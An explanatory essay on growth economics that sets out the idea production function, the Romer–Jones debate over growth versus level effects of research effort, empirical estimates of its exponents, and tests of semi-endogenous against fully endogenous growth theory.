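# Increasing returns in knowledge production, and whether global research networks raise long-run growth

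## Why the number of people looking for ideas could matter for growth

Economic growth is a lasting rise in what an economy produces per person. In the United States, output per person has risen by around 2% a year for 150 years (Jones, 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). Growth theory is the branch of economics that tries to explain this rise. Its standard model in the early 1980s, published by Robert Solow in 1956, assumed that nothing people did inside the economy could speed up or slow down technological progress. Solow also showed that equipment alone cannot keep growth going, because each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before. Lasting growth therefore has to come from technology, but the model does not explain where technology comes from.

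In the 1980s, Paul Romer and other economists began to build models in which technology comes from people who set out to find it, such as researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. In such models, the number of people searching might matter a great deal, because any number of people can use the same idea at once.

### Nonrival ideas and increasing returns

A good is rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it, and nonrival if any number of people can use it at once. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on this distinction. One of Romer's favourite examples is oral rehydration therapy, which Jones (2019) describes in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. Until recently, millions of children in developing countries died of diarrhoea, partly because parents withheld fluids from sick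 children. The remedy is to dissolve a little sugar, salt and a few cheap minerals in water, in the right proportions. The ingredients are rival, since two children cannot drink the same glass, but the recipe is nonrival, since once somebody had discovered it, it could save any number of children every year.

Any number of people can use a nonrival idea at once, but a patent or encryption can still keep them from using it, which is how firms earn back the cost of research. Romer distinguishes ideas from skills by contrasting a design with the ability to add. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and the skill is lost when its owner dies, whereas copying a design costs next to nothing compared with creating it.

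From nonrivalry Romer drew what economists call the replication argument. Suppose a firm wants to double its output of computers. It can build an identical factory across the street, on the same amount of land, with the same equipment and equally good workers. Output doubles, and nobody has to invent the computer a second time. Now suppose that the firm also has better ideas to work with. Output then more than doubles. Write A for the technology level (the stock of useful ideas), X for all the rival inputs together, and F(A, X) for output:

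F(A, 2X) = 2 × F(A, X)

F(2A, 2X) > 2 × F(A, X)

The second line holds whenever better ideas help production at all. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, meaning that raising every input, including ideas, by a given percentage raises output by a larger percentage.

Romer gives the example of a firm that makes disk drives. The firm uses 10,000 hours of engineering to design a 20-megabyte drive, which one factory and 100 workers then produce. Adding a second factory and another 100 workers doubles the storage the firm produces each year. If the firm had put 20,000 hours into the design, it could have had a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make. Doubling the design work, factories and workers therefore triples the storage produced. Doubling the engineering raises the drive's capacity by only half, so research in this example has diminishing returns even though production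 as a whole has increasing returns. The replication argument concerns the use of ideas and doesn't establish how hard they are to find.

A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program once somebody has written it. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the stock per person, as Jones stresses. Adding car workers produces more cars but not more cars per worker, while adding researchers produces more ideas that everybody can use. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. A larger population that devotes the same share of its resources to research should therefore get more technology.

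### Measuring the level of technology

Nobody can count useful ideas, so economists infer the level of technology from how much output an economy gets from given inputs. The usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP), an index of output divided by an index of labour and capital combined. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) that the output of private businesses outside farming grew by 2.6% in 2025, while their combined inputs grew by 1.7%. TFP growth, the difference between the two, was 0.8% after rounding. It averaged 0.9% a year from 1987 to 2025.

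Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is a remainder that includes whatever the inputs don't explain. The bureau says this covers gains in efficiency, returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses, as well as new technology. TFP in Italy and Spain declined for two decades, though neither country can have lost its stock of ideas in that time, and Jones attributes the decline to a worsening allocation of resources. He puts US TFP growth since the 1950s at 1.3% a year, in units that give higher figures than the bureau's. He attributes 1.0 percentage point of that to ideas and tentatively assigns the other 0.3 to better allocation, mainly because falling discrimination let women and Black Americans into work that suited their talents. He admits that the 0.3 is very uncertain, which makes any estimate of how fast "technology" has grown at least as uncertain.

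### Doubling times

Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. Dividing 69 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate number of years income takes to double (Lucas, 1988, *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*). Between 1960 and 1980, income per person grew by 1.4% a year in India and 7% in South Korea. At those rates, it would double in about 50 years in India and about ten in South Korea. Over 50 years, Indian income would double once and Korean income five times, a 32-fold rise.

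Those calculations assume a constant growth rate. In the table below, a quantity starts at 1 and first doubles after 35 years, which is growth of about 2% a year. Each later doubling then takes the same time as the one before, twice as long, or half as long. Each entry gives the year the quantity reaches a given size, with the years since the previous doubling in brackets.

| Size | Constant growth rate | Falling growth rate | Growth rate that rises with size |
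|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 (35) | 35 (35) | 35 (35) |
| 4 | 70 (35) | 105 (70) | 52.5 (17.5) |
| 8 | 105 (35) | 245 (140) | 61.3 (8.8) |
| 16 | 140 (35) | 525 (280) | 65.6 (4.4) |

Growth at a constant rate is exponential growth. In the column with the falling rate, the quantity gains the same amount every year, which is a shrinking share of the growing total. The last column shows hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity's size. Its doubling times (35, 17.5, 8.8, 4.4 and so on) add up to 70 years, so the quantity passes every finite size before year 70. Nothing real becomes infinite, so a process of this kind has to break down or change its character before then.

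In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) distinguishes exponential growth from hyperbolic growth, which people often call exponential. Exponential growth has a constant rate. If the number of people carrying a virus doubles every week, it grows by 100% a week however many carriers there are. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with size. Over the millennia, the world economy has on average doubled faster the larger it became, and its last doubling in his figures took only from 2000 to 2019.

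For most of its course, hyperbolic growth looks like stagnation. The blog essay *1960*, on Slate Star Codex, describes a hypothetical world that starts with 100 million people in the year 1 and takes a thousand years to double. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the population is 400 million in 1500 and 1.6 billion in 1875, and it becomes infinite by 2000.

### The Malthusian economy

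A growth rate that rises with size needs some feedback to drive it, and for most of history the candidate is population. In a Malthusian economy, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, better technology produces more people and leaves income per person about the same. Kremer's model of such an economy assumes that land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less output, and that population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Suppose a better plough raises everyone's output by 10%. Families are better off for a while and their numbers grow, but the extra people must share the same land, and income per person falls back to where it began. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous figure, the population ends up about 33% larger (1.1 cubed) and no richer. This fits Roodman's account, in which most people lived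 barely above subsistence until 1800. If more people also find more ideas, as Kremer assumes, then better technology increases the population, and the larger population improves technology faster.

### Growth effects and level effects

Economies stopped working that way in the last two centuries, and for a modern economy it matters a good deal what kind of gain a larger research effort brings. Lucas distinguishes growth effects, which change the long-run growth rate, from level effects, which raise or lower the whole path of income without changing its slope. The classic example of a level effect is saving. In Solow's model, a country that saves more ends up richer than one that saves less, but it doesn't grow faster in the long run.

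The table compares three economies that all start with an income of 1. One grows at 2% a year forever, and another at 3%. The third gains a one-time 26% at the start and then grows at 2% a year.

| Income after | 2% for ever | 3% for ever | One gain of 26%, then 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.22 | 1.34 | 1.54 |
| 25 years | 1.64 | 2.09 | 2.07 |
| 50 years | 2.69 | 4.38 | 3.39 |
| 100 years | 7.24 | 19.22 | 9.13 |

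The economy with the one-time gain stays ahead of the one growing at 3% for almost 24 years, but after 100 years it is less than half as rich. It remains permanently 26% richer than the economy growing at 2% without the gain, equivalent to a head start of about twelve years.

The 26% is a realistic size. It is what one doubling of research effort would add to US technology in the long run, on a rough estimate by Jones under which the effort has to rise eightfold for technology to double. (Three doublings of effort give one doubling of technology, and the cube root of 2 is 1.26.)

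Level effects are hard to recognise because they arrive gradually. Lucas notes that a reform that raises output by 5%, which he calls enormous, adds only half a percentage point a year to growth if it takes ten years to work through. The effects of schooling took far longer. Average education in the United States rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and Jones estimates that this added about half a percentage point to growth every year. To people at the time, that contribution would have looked permanent. But people cannot spend an ever larger part of their lives in school, and American attainment has levelled off since the 1990s. Decades of fast growth are therefore not enough to show that whatever caused them has a growth effect.

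### Growth rate or level?

Romer and Jones disagree about whether a larger or better connected research effort permanently raises the growth rate or only raises the level of technology. Romer argued in 1990 that it raises the growth rate. In his model, larger markets induce more research and faster growth, but the relevant measure of size is the stock of trained people, not the total population. He also argued that a huge home population, such as China's or India's, is no substitute for trade with the rest of the world. Jones also starts from the nonrivalry of ideas, but concludes that the number of researchers determines the level of technology, which keeps growing only if that number does. Their disagreement is about the idea production function, the equation that relates new ideas per year to research effort and existing ideas.

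A country's growth rarely depends on its own research alone. Jones remarks that nobody believes Luxembourg or Singapore grows only on the ideas of its own researchers. Everyone can use a nonrival idea, but it has to reach them first, so links between researchers may matter as well as their number.

The answer matters for economic forecasts because machines now do part of the research, and software can be multiplied faster than trained people can. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, with AI assistance the likely main cause. If research effort has a growth effect, even one large increase in machine researchers would permanently raise the economy's growth rate, but if it has only a level effect,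 faster growth lasts only as long as the machine effort keeps expanding fast enough.

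## What increasing returns means in the production of knowledge

Romer and Jones differ over one exponent in the idea production function. Jones gave the function its usual form in 1995:

new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, which economists usually measure by the number of researchers or by research spending divided by wages. A is again the technology level. δ is a constant that covers everything else that affects how productive research is.

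The exponent λ is the percentage by which new ideas per year rise when research effort, R, rises by 1% at a given moment. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies new ideas per year by 2^0.5, or 1.41. The exponent φ measures the response to existing knowledge, and it can be positive or negative. With φ = −1, doubling the stock of knowledge halves the number of new ideas the same researchers find each year.

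### From new ideas to a growth rate

The growth rate of technology is the year's new ideas as a share of the stock, so dividing both sides by A gives:

growth rate of technology = δ × R^λ × A^(−β), where β = 1 − φ

Suppose φ is 0.5, which makes β 0.5 as well, and a team adds one idea a year to a stock of 100, so technology grows by 1%. When the stock reaches 400, the same team finds two ideas a year, but growth falls to 0.5%. A given percentage improvement has become harder to achieve even though each idea is easier to find. Economists often blur this distinction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) describes ideas as "fished-out" whenever φ is below one, while *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) compares research to fishing in a shrinking stock only when φ is below zero.

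Now let research effort grow at a steady rate n, perhaps because the population grows and a constant share of it does research. R^λ then grows at λn, which speeds technology up, while A^β grows at β times technology's own growth rate, which slows it down. If technology is growing faster than λn/β, the slowing effect is the larger and growth falls. If technology is growing more slowly than that, growth rises. With β above zero, it therefore settles at:

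long-run growth rate of technology = λn/β = r × n

With λ = 1, β = 3 and effort growing at 3% a year, technology grows at 1% a year. δ and the share of people in research affect the level of technology but not its steady growth rate. Rearranging the growth equation shows that, on the steady path, A is proportional to R^r, where r = λ/β, so each doubling of effort multiplies technology by 2^r.

If the research workforce stops growing, technological growth slows toward zero. If the initial growth rate is g, the rate after t years is g/(1 + βgt). With β = 3 and initial growth of 1% a year, the rate halves in 33 years and falls to 0.25% after a century.

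### One doubling of research effort

Jones considers values close to λ = 1 and β = 3 consistent with US data. Suppose effort has been growing at 3% a year and technology at 1%. If effort then doubles overnight and keeps growing at 3% from its new level, growth in technology immediately doubles to 2%. But faster growth brings researchers to harder problems sooner, so growth in technology falls back toward 1%.

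| Years after the doubling | Growth rate of technology | Technology compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | same |
| 10 | 1.59% | 8% higher |
| 25 | 1.31% | 15% higher |
| 50 | 1.13% | 21% higher |
| 100 | 1.03% | 25% higher |
| Long run | 1.00% | 26% higher |

The gain is 26% because r is 1/3 and 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. About half of the gain arrives in the first 20 years, and growth averages almost 1.8% during the first decade. A further 26% gain requires doubling the number of researchers again, which takes twice as many additional researchers as the previous doubling.

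### Four claims called increasing returns

Economists use "increasing returns" for at least four claims about knowledge:

- Output more than doubles when ideas and all the other inputs to production double.
- Researchers together find more than in proportion to their number, so λ is above one.
- Known ideas help people find new ones, so φ is above zero.
- Doubling both research effort and the stock of ideas more than doubles the flow of new ideas, so λ + φ is above one.

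The claim about output follows from the replication argument. In Jones's simplest model, output equals A^σ times the number of production workers, and the claim holds for any σ above zero. It would hold even if researchers duplicated much of each other's work and every discovery made the next one harder. Knowledge can also grow with strongly increasing returns without adding anything to output. For example, chess players might find new openings faster the more openings they knew, but this would not increase what factories produce.

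The other three claims depend on λ and φ. In the table below, the middle columns show how the flow of new ideas changes when effort, the stock of ideas or both double. The last column gives the growth rate of technology after a century with a fixed workforce, starting from 1%.

| λ | φ | Effort doubles | Stock doubles | Both double | Growth after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 | × 1.41 | × 0.25 | × 0.35 | 0.25% |
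| 1.2 | −1 | × 2.30 | × 0.50 | × 1.15 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | × 1.41 | × 1.23 | × 1.74 | 0.59% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | × 1.62 | × 1.41 | × 2.30 | 0.67% |
| 1.5 | −0.2 | × 2.83 | × 0.87 | × 2.46 | 0.45% |

With λ at 1.2 and φ at −1, researchers benefit from having more colleagues but not from past discoveries. With λ at 0.5 and φ at 0.3, past discoveries help, but doubling both the number of researchers and the stock of discoveries still less than doubles the flow of new ideas. λ + φ can exceed one only if λ is above one or φ is above zero, and the last two rows show that either condition can be enough without the other.

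Some of the confusion comes from a simplification. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, describes φ above zero as increasing returns in the production of new ideas. His model there sets λ to one, so φ above zero is the same condition as λ + φ above one. The two conditions differ when researchers duplicate each other's work, because λ is then below one.

Growth fades in every row. With a fixed workforce, R^λ is constant, so growth can continue only if φ is at least one, however high λ is. This requires far more than known ideas helping researchers find new ones, because each doubling of the stock has to at least double what every researcher finds. Romer's 1990 model assumes that φ is exactly one, which produces permanent growth from a constant number of researchers. The same assumption implies that growth accelerates without limit if the number of researchers keeps rising.

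The four claims matter more when better technology enlarges the research effort. If effort rises in proportion to technology, new ideas rise with A^(λ + φ), and growth accelerates when λ + φ is above one, which is the same as r above one. The threshold is lower if society pays for research out of output and output grows through investment. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) model an economy in which capital does both the producing and the research. Growth becomes hyperbolic there when r + α exceeds one, where α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, need a similar condition to rule out ever-rising growth in a model where research uses up part of output. So growth can accelerate even when r is well below one, depending on how far research effort can expand along with the economy.

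### Forces behind the exponents

The main reason to expect λ to be below one is duplication, which Jones and Williams call "stepping on toes". It can be accidental, as when two researchers independently find the same improvement in inkjet printing, or deliberate, as when firms race each other to patent a faster computer chip. Either way, society spends research effort twice on one idea. Duplication is likely to increase as more people work on a problem at once.

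Specialisation has the opposite effect. A lone researcher has to build the instruments, run the experiments and analyse the results, and does some of this badly. In a larger workforce, each task can go to somebody who does little else. Researchers also gain from sharing what they learn, because they can avoid approaches that have already failed, and a method from one field sometimes solves a problem in another. If these gains outweigh duplication, λ exceeds one, which Almeida and colleagues interpret as researchers complementing each other.

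How much firms gain from each other's research is uncertain. *What do we know about R&D spillovers and productivity?*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), found a positive average effect on productivity, usually smaller than the effect of a firm's own research. When the analysis gave weight to studies with adequate statistical power, the effect was too small to matter in practice, though it was large among the rich countries of the OECD.

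Better links between researchers could raise δ or λ, but only a higher λ would raise long-run growth. Links raise δ if they save a constant share of everybody's work. With β = 3, doubling δ raises the level of technology by 26%. Links raise λ if they stop duplication from getting worse as the workforce expands, and growth is then higher for as long as the workforce keeps expanding. With effort growing at 3% a year and β at 3, a rise in λ from 0.5 to 1 would double the growth of technology from 0.5% to 1% a year.

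The exponent φ likewise reflects a balance of opposing forces. Earlier ideas can make later discoveries easier, as calculus, the microscope and the computer did. But people also tend to find the easy ideas first. Jones compares this to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

A common reply is that the supply of possible ideas is practically unlimited. Twenty steps in assembling a computer chip can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, and trying one per second since the universe began would have covered less than a fifth of them. Jones repeats a response attributed to the economist George Akerlof, "Yes, but how many of them are like chicken ice cream?" The number of possible combinations shows that ideas need not run out, but it has little bearing on φ, which depends on how quickly researchers can find the useful ones.

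Existing knowledge also creates a burden of learning, because a newcomer has to master part of it before adding to it, and that part grows. A researcher who finishes training at 25 and retires at 65 has 40 years for discovery, while one who finishes at 30 has 35, an eighth less. Researchers can avoid some of this learning by choosing a narrower field, but then they need more colleagues to cover the rest. In the equation, the extra learning appears as a lower φ if R, the measure of effort, counts everyone with a research job, or as a smaller R if it counts only time spent on discovery.

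A very negative φ may make the stock of knowledge shrink at times, as well as slowing its growth. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which knowledge also becomes obsolete. After a burst of discovery, new ideas can become so hard to find that they no longer replace the obsolete ones. The stock then shrinks, discovery becomes easier and the cycle begins again. The parameter values that produce the more complex cycles are a theoretical stress test, not estimates from data. Le Van and colleagues also note an offsetting effect: more knowledge makes the economy richer, so it can spend more on research.

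### Estimating the returns to research

The easiest of these quantities to estimate is r. If technology and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. Erdil and colleagues apply this to US data assembled by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors. From 1948 to 2014, total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and his co-authors got about 0.32 by a related method, assuming λ = 1.

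The division can mislead when growth has not been steady. For the chess program Stockfish, it gives an r of 2.4, about three times the 0.83 that Erdil and colleagues obtained from a fuller statistical model. Their model adds random fluctuations to the idea production function, and they estimate the exponents that make the observed history most probable. For the US economy, the best fit is λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, which gives an r of 0.25. The three methods agree fairly well on r, but they all use the same two data series.

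The separate values of λ and β are much less certain, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5, because effort and technology have risen together. If effort grew steadily by 4% a year and technology by 1%, the history would fit λ = 0.5 with β = 2, λ = 1 with β = 4, or λ = 2 with β = 8, since r is 0.25 in each case. All three pairs also imply the same long-run gain from doubling effort, about 19%, but the initial jump in growth differs. Growth would jump to 1.4%, 2% or 4%, and the higher the jump, the faster it would fade.

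We could tell the pairs of λ and β values apart only if research effort had sometimes surged or stalled, and the US record is too smooth. The correlation between the two series is 0.974, where 1 would mean that they moved together perfectly. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, because of this, 67 years of data are only as useful for telling λ from β as about three years would otherwise be.

They also tested whether research effort had any effect at all, and could not reject a λ of zero at the usual level of significance (p = 0.13). Bloom's data alone are therefore only weak evidence that more researchers caused productivity to rise, though they don't show that research is useless. If technology had advanced at a steady pace for some unrelated reason while the number of researchers happened to grow, the two series would look much as they do. Trusting the estimate of r therefore requires other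 grounds for believing that research matters, such as the histories of particular inventions. The measure of effort is also open to question. It divides investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, and a graduate in 1949 was a different kind of worker from one in 2015.

### Why estimates of φ run from −2 to above one

Other economists have compared countries, regions or industries, often using patents to measure ideas. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of λ from 0.10 to 0.85 and of φ from 0.02 to 1.44. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) pooled such estimates and found an average φ below one but close to it. Research Bulletin's *Meta-analytical Spillovers* puts the average at around 0.8, with no sign that journals had favoured the more striking results. Estimates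 tend to be higher when studies count foreign research among the inputs, and lower when they cover only rich economies or measure knowledge by something other than patents. In *The Production of Knowledge* (2017), a working paper by the same two economists, the confidence interval extended above one, so the pooled evidence did not rule out Romer's assumption.

Erdil and colleagues note that a companion meta-analysis found fairly strong diminishing returns, with an average λ of about 0.2. At that value, doubling research effort at a given moment yields only 15% more new ideas. Dividing a λ of 0.2 by a β of 0.2 gives an r of one, several times the figure for the US economy.

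Much of that gap may come from how A is measured. Suppose β is 0.2 when A is measured in patents, and that 1% more patents raise productivity by only 0.1%. When A is measured by productivity instead, β is 2, because a 1% rise in productivity takes 10% more patents. φ therefore falls from 0.8 to −1 even though the research is the same. A φ estimated from patents needs adjusting before it is used to forecast productivity.

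Studies that use other methods also disagree. Almeida and colleagues compare three estimates of φ. Bloom and his co-authors obtained −2.1, James Ang and Jakob Madsen obtained 0.98 using data on 26 countries from 1870 to 2010, and Klüppel and Knott obtained 1.02 to 1.24 using a direct measure of research productivity that they built. But Klüppel and Knott also obtained a λ of −0.1, which taken literally means that more research effort reduces the flow of new ideas. That is hard to believe, and it is a reason for caution about their φ too.

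Whether φ is just below or just above one determines what a fixed workforce can achieve in the very long run, but makes little difference within a century. If growth starts at 1% and the workforce stays fixed, growth after 100 years would be 0.98% with φ at 0.98 and 1.02% with φ at 1.02. With φ at −2.1, it would be 0.24%.

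## More researchers without faster growth: the modern record

If φ is exactly one, as Romer assumed in 1990, β is zero and the growth equation reduces to:

growth rate of technology = δ × R^λ

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman (1991) and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt (1992) published models of the same form. In Aghion and Howitt's model, each innovation is a new version of an existing product that improves on the last by a fixed percentage. A team that finds a 10% improvement every five years then raises quality by about 1.9% a year, however good the product already is.

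In all three models, a larger research workforce raises the growth rate. The simplified versions that Jones compares set λ to one and put a fixed share of the workforce into research, so an economy with twice as many workers grows twice as fast. If the research workforce expands by 4% a year, technology growth rises from 1% a year to more than 7% after 50 years.

Comparing large countries with small ones is a poor test of this scale effect. Ideas and goods cross borders, so the effect depends on the size of the market they reach, and a country's population may be a bad guide to that. Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, describes an extensive search by Backus, Kehoe and Kehoe, who found that larger economies had faster growth in manufacturing but found no such link for GDP as a whole.

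### Jones's objection and his repair

*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) tested the prediction over time by comparing the number of researchers with productivity growth. From the early 1950s, the number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States rose more than fivefold, but productivity growth did not rise. It averaged 1.4% a year between 1950 and 2000, according to *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (Ha and Howitt, 2006). If growth had started at that rate, a fivefold rise in researchers should have taken it to 7% with λ = 1, and to more than 3% even with λ = 0.5. The same pattern appeared in other rich economies. Ha and Howitt disagree with Jones about almost everything that follows, but they accept that this record "effectively refuted" the first models.

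Jones kept most of Romer's model and changed the exponent. With φ below one, β is above zero and each further percentage gain takes more work, so research effort can rise while growth stays steady. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. People still choose to do the research that produces technology, but technology's long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given, and not on the share of people in research. In fully endogenous growth, a constant research effort, or a constant share of resources, sustains growth for ever. Le Van and colleagues let research use part of the economy's output as well as labour, and find that saving more or doing research more efficiently still affects only the level, not the long-run growth rate.

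Young objected that Jones had removed the scale effect on growth only by removing long-run growth. In Jones's model with a constant population, researchers' productivity does not keep pace with productivity elsewhere, so labour gradually moves from research into production and growth stops. Romer had introduced the assumption that φ = 1 to avoid this problem in earlier models.

Jones replies that steady exponential growth always needs some quantity that grows in proportion to its own size. Assuming that ideas grow this way is arbitrary, whereas people, like dividing cells, do reproduce in proportion to their number. This is a good reason to assume proportional growth in population rather than in ideas, but not a reason to expect population to keep growing.

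### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Many things affect a country's productivity, so the national record alone cannot show that research has become harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, therefore also studied particular technologies. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. Research productivity would stay constant if β were zero and λ one, but it falls as the technology improves if β is above zero.

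The best-known example is computer chips. From the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year. This pattern is known as Moore's law. The research effort behind each doubling rose more than 18-fold as Intel, Samsung and other firms spent more to keep up the pace. If β had been zero, the same rise in effort would have made chip density grow by more than 600% a year.

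Chips also have the lowest β of the technologies in the study. Research effort grew by around 7% a year while density grew by 35%, and dividing the first by the second gives a β of 0.2. Research productivity fell quickly because chips improved so quickly, not because each improvement made the next much harder. Crop yields improved far more slowly despite a large increase in research, so their β is high. The last column of the table shows what each β means in practice, with λ set to one.

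| Technology | β | Research effort needed to keep the same growth rate once the technology has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| US economy (total factor productivity) | 3 | 8 times as much |
| Corn and soybean yields | 6 to 7 | 64 to 128 times as much |

Data on cotton and wheat, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and individual firms also pointed to a β above zero. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for the whole economy and by 8 to 10% a year for individual firms. At the economy-wide rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* considers these findings alongside complementary evidence from other studies and reaches much the same conclusion, with the qualification that innovation mostly, but not always, gets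 harder.

A common objection is that the average researcher has become less able, perhaps because the profession recruited less talented people as it grew. Bloom and colleagues' measure partly allows for this, because it divides research spending by a standard wage and so counts a researcher on half pay as half a researcher. It misses any decline in ability that pay does not reflect. But for such a decline to explain the whole result, the average chip researcher would have to be about one-eighteenth as able as in the early 1970s, after adjusting for pay. A smaller decline would show up as a λ below one, which would lower the estimate of β but leave r at about a third.

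Mismeasured output is a more serious concern for the economy-wide evidence than for the case studies. Productivity statistics may miss quality improvements and free services. But mismeasurement could reconcile the first models with the data only if it had grown so much that true productivity growth was several times the official figure. Transistors and bushels are easier to count, but chip designers also worked on power use and reliability, and plant breeders spend part of their time stopping pests and diseases from reducing yields. Some of the research that Bloom and colleagues counted therefore produced benefits that their output measures missed, so research productivity may have fallen less than it appears.

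Another reading is that ideas are no harder to find than before, but research organisations have got worse at finding them. The blog Nintil points out that the chip result depends heavily on which firms are included, and that including Intel sharply lowers measured research productivity. Some companies may therefore have declined. Klüppel and Knott, whose estimates of φ above one appeared earlier, agree that aggregate research productivity has fallen, but suspect that the causes are poor management of research and a growing imbalance between research and development, with universities doing more of the research. Almeida and colleagues cite a related estimate by Liu and Ma that badly allocated research has lowered annual growth by about 0.68 percentage points since the 2000s.

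Better management could restore some of the lost growth if the problem lies in organisations, but not if ideas themselves are harder to find. Intel's troubles can't explain the fall in research productivity for soybeans, though, and a fall across such different fields is hard to attribute to management alone. Re-estimates for the whole economy have not changed the results much. Erdil and colleagues estimate r at about a quarter, which is close to the original figure, but they use the same data.

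### More products instead of harder ideas

Young proposed another way to reconcile a growing research effort with steady growth. He took it from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who wrote a history of invention in merchant shipping. In 1935 Gilfillan argued that a larger population should invent more, because it has "more mouths to eat the innovation" and more eyes to find it. He was troubled that US patents per person had not risen between 1883 and 1933, although the market had grown and many more people had technical training.

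Gilfillan also noticed that inventors tend to solve the same problem in many ways at about the same time. James Watt designed a linkage to guide the piston rod of his steam engine, and a 1901 book listed 20 ways to do the same job. Gilfillan found 18 radically different methods of contraception in another book, and counted four ways to run a powered ship without a stoker.

Young argues that a larger market makes it profitable to develop more of these alternatives, and that each needs its own researchers to keep improving. Suppose that 1,000 researchers work on ten products, 100 to each. If the economy doubles in size, 2,000 researchers work on 20 products. Each product still has 100 researchers and improves as fast as before. Consumers get a one-time gain from the wider choice, but the long-run growth rate does not rise.

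Pietro Peretto, Howitt and others built models on the same principle. They keep φ = 1 for each product, so growth depends on the share of resources that goes into research and can continue without population growth. In most of these models, a permanent increase in that share raises the long-run growth rate. In Young's model, neither opening an economy to trade nor even a general subsidy to innovation does so. After an economy opens to trade, the larger market fills up with new varieties and people are better off, but growth is no faster. Young adds that a larger market could even slow growth, since wider choice may weaken the incentive to improve quality.

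The weak point of the argument is how fast the number of products grows. Write L for the population, s for the share of people in research, and v for the percentage by which the number of products rises when the population rises by 1%. In suitable units, Jones's comparison of the models comes down to:

research effort per product = s × L^(1 − v)

L drops out only if v is exactly one. If v is below one, the number of products grows more slowly than the population, each product gets more and more researchers, and growth accelerates as in Romer's model. If v is above one, each product gets fewer and fewer researchers, and growth from improving products fades away. The remaining growth comes from new varieties and depends on population growth, as in Jones's own theory. Nothing obvious keeps v at exactly one. Jones calls the combined requirement of v = 1 and φ = 1 a double knife-edge.

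But if v is only slightly below 1, the difference may take a very long time to matter. With population growing by 1% a year and v at 0.9, effort per product rises by 0.1% a year and takes almost 700 years to double. With v at 0.5, it takes about 140 years. Jones's point is therefore a strong objection to the claim that growth can continue forever on these terms, but a weaker objection to the theory as an account of one century.

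The requirement that φ equal one for each product is easier to check, and the evidence for it is less favorable. Bloom and colleagues chose chips and corn as case studies partly to test it, since each is close to a single product line. If β is above zero for each product, improvement slows even when v is one and the number of researchers per product stays constant. There is some evidence that research does spread out as the economy grows. Laincz and Peretto used research staff per business establishment as a stand-in for research per product, and found that it was stable from 1964 to 2001, as the theory requires. But an establishment is only a rough substitute for a product, and constant staffing does not show that those staff remain equally productive.

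### Testing the two theories against each other

Both theories can explain why growth did not rise with the number of researchers, but they imply different outcomes when research effort grows more slowly. If β is above zero, technology growth should eventually slow too. If products absorb the extra researchers, technology growth should continue as long as the economy devotes a constant share of its resources to research.

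Ha and Howitt used data from the second half of the twentieth century to test Jones's theory against the fully endogenous theory. The number of researchers in the five largest rich economies grew by an average of 4.7% a year between 1950 and 2000, but that growth rate fell by more than two-thirds over the period. US productivity growth had no overall trend. It dropped between 1964 and 1975 and then recovered, whereas under Jones's theory the slowdown in research growth would have made it rise and then fall. The share of US GDP spent on research and development stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% from 1957 to 2000, as the fully endogenous theory requires.

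Ha and Howitt then applied two formal tests. If Jones is right, productivity and research effort should be cointegrated, meaning that both may wander but they keep a stable long-run relationship. They found no such relationship, but the share of GDP spent on research did keep returning to a stable level. They note that failing to find a relationship doesn't prove there is none.

The other test was forecasting. They fitted each theory to the data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995, then used it with the actual later research figures to forecast productivity up to 2000. The semi-endogenous forecast repeatedly predicted a slowdown that did not happen. It did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, and its average error was almost twice as large.

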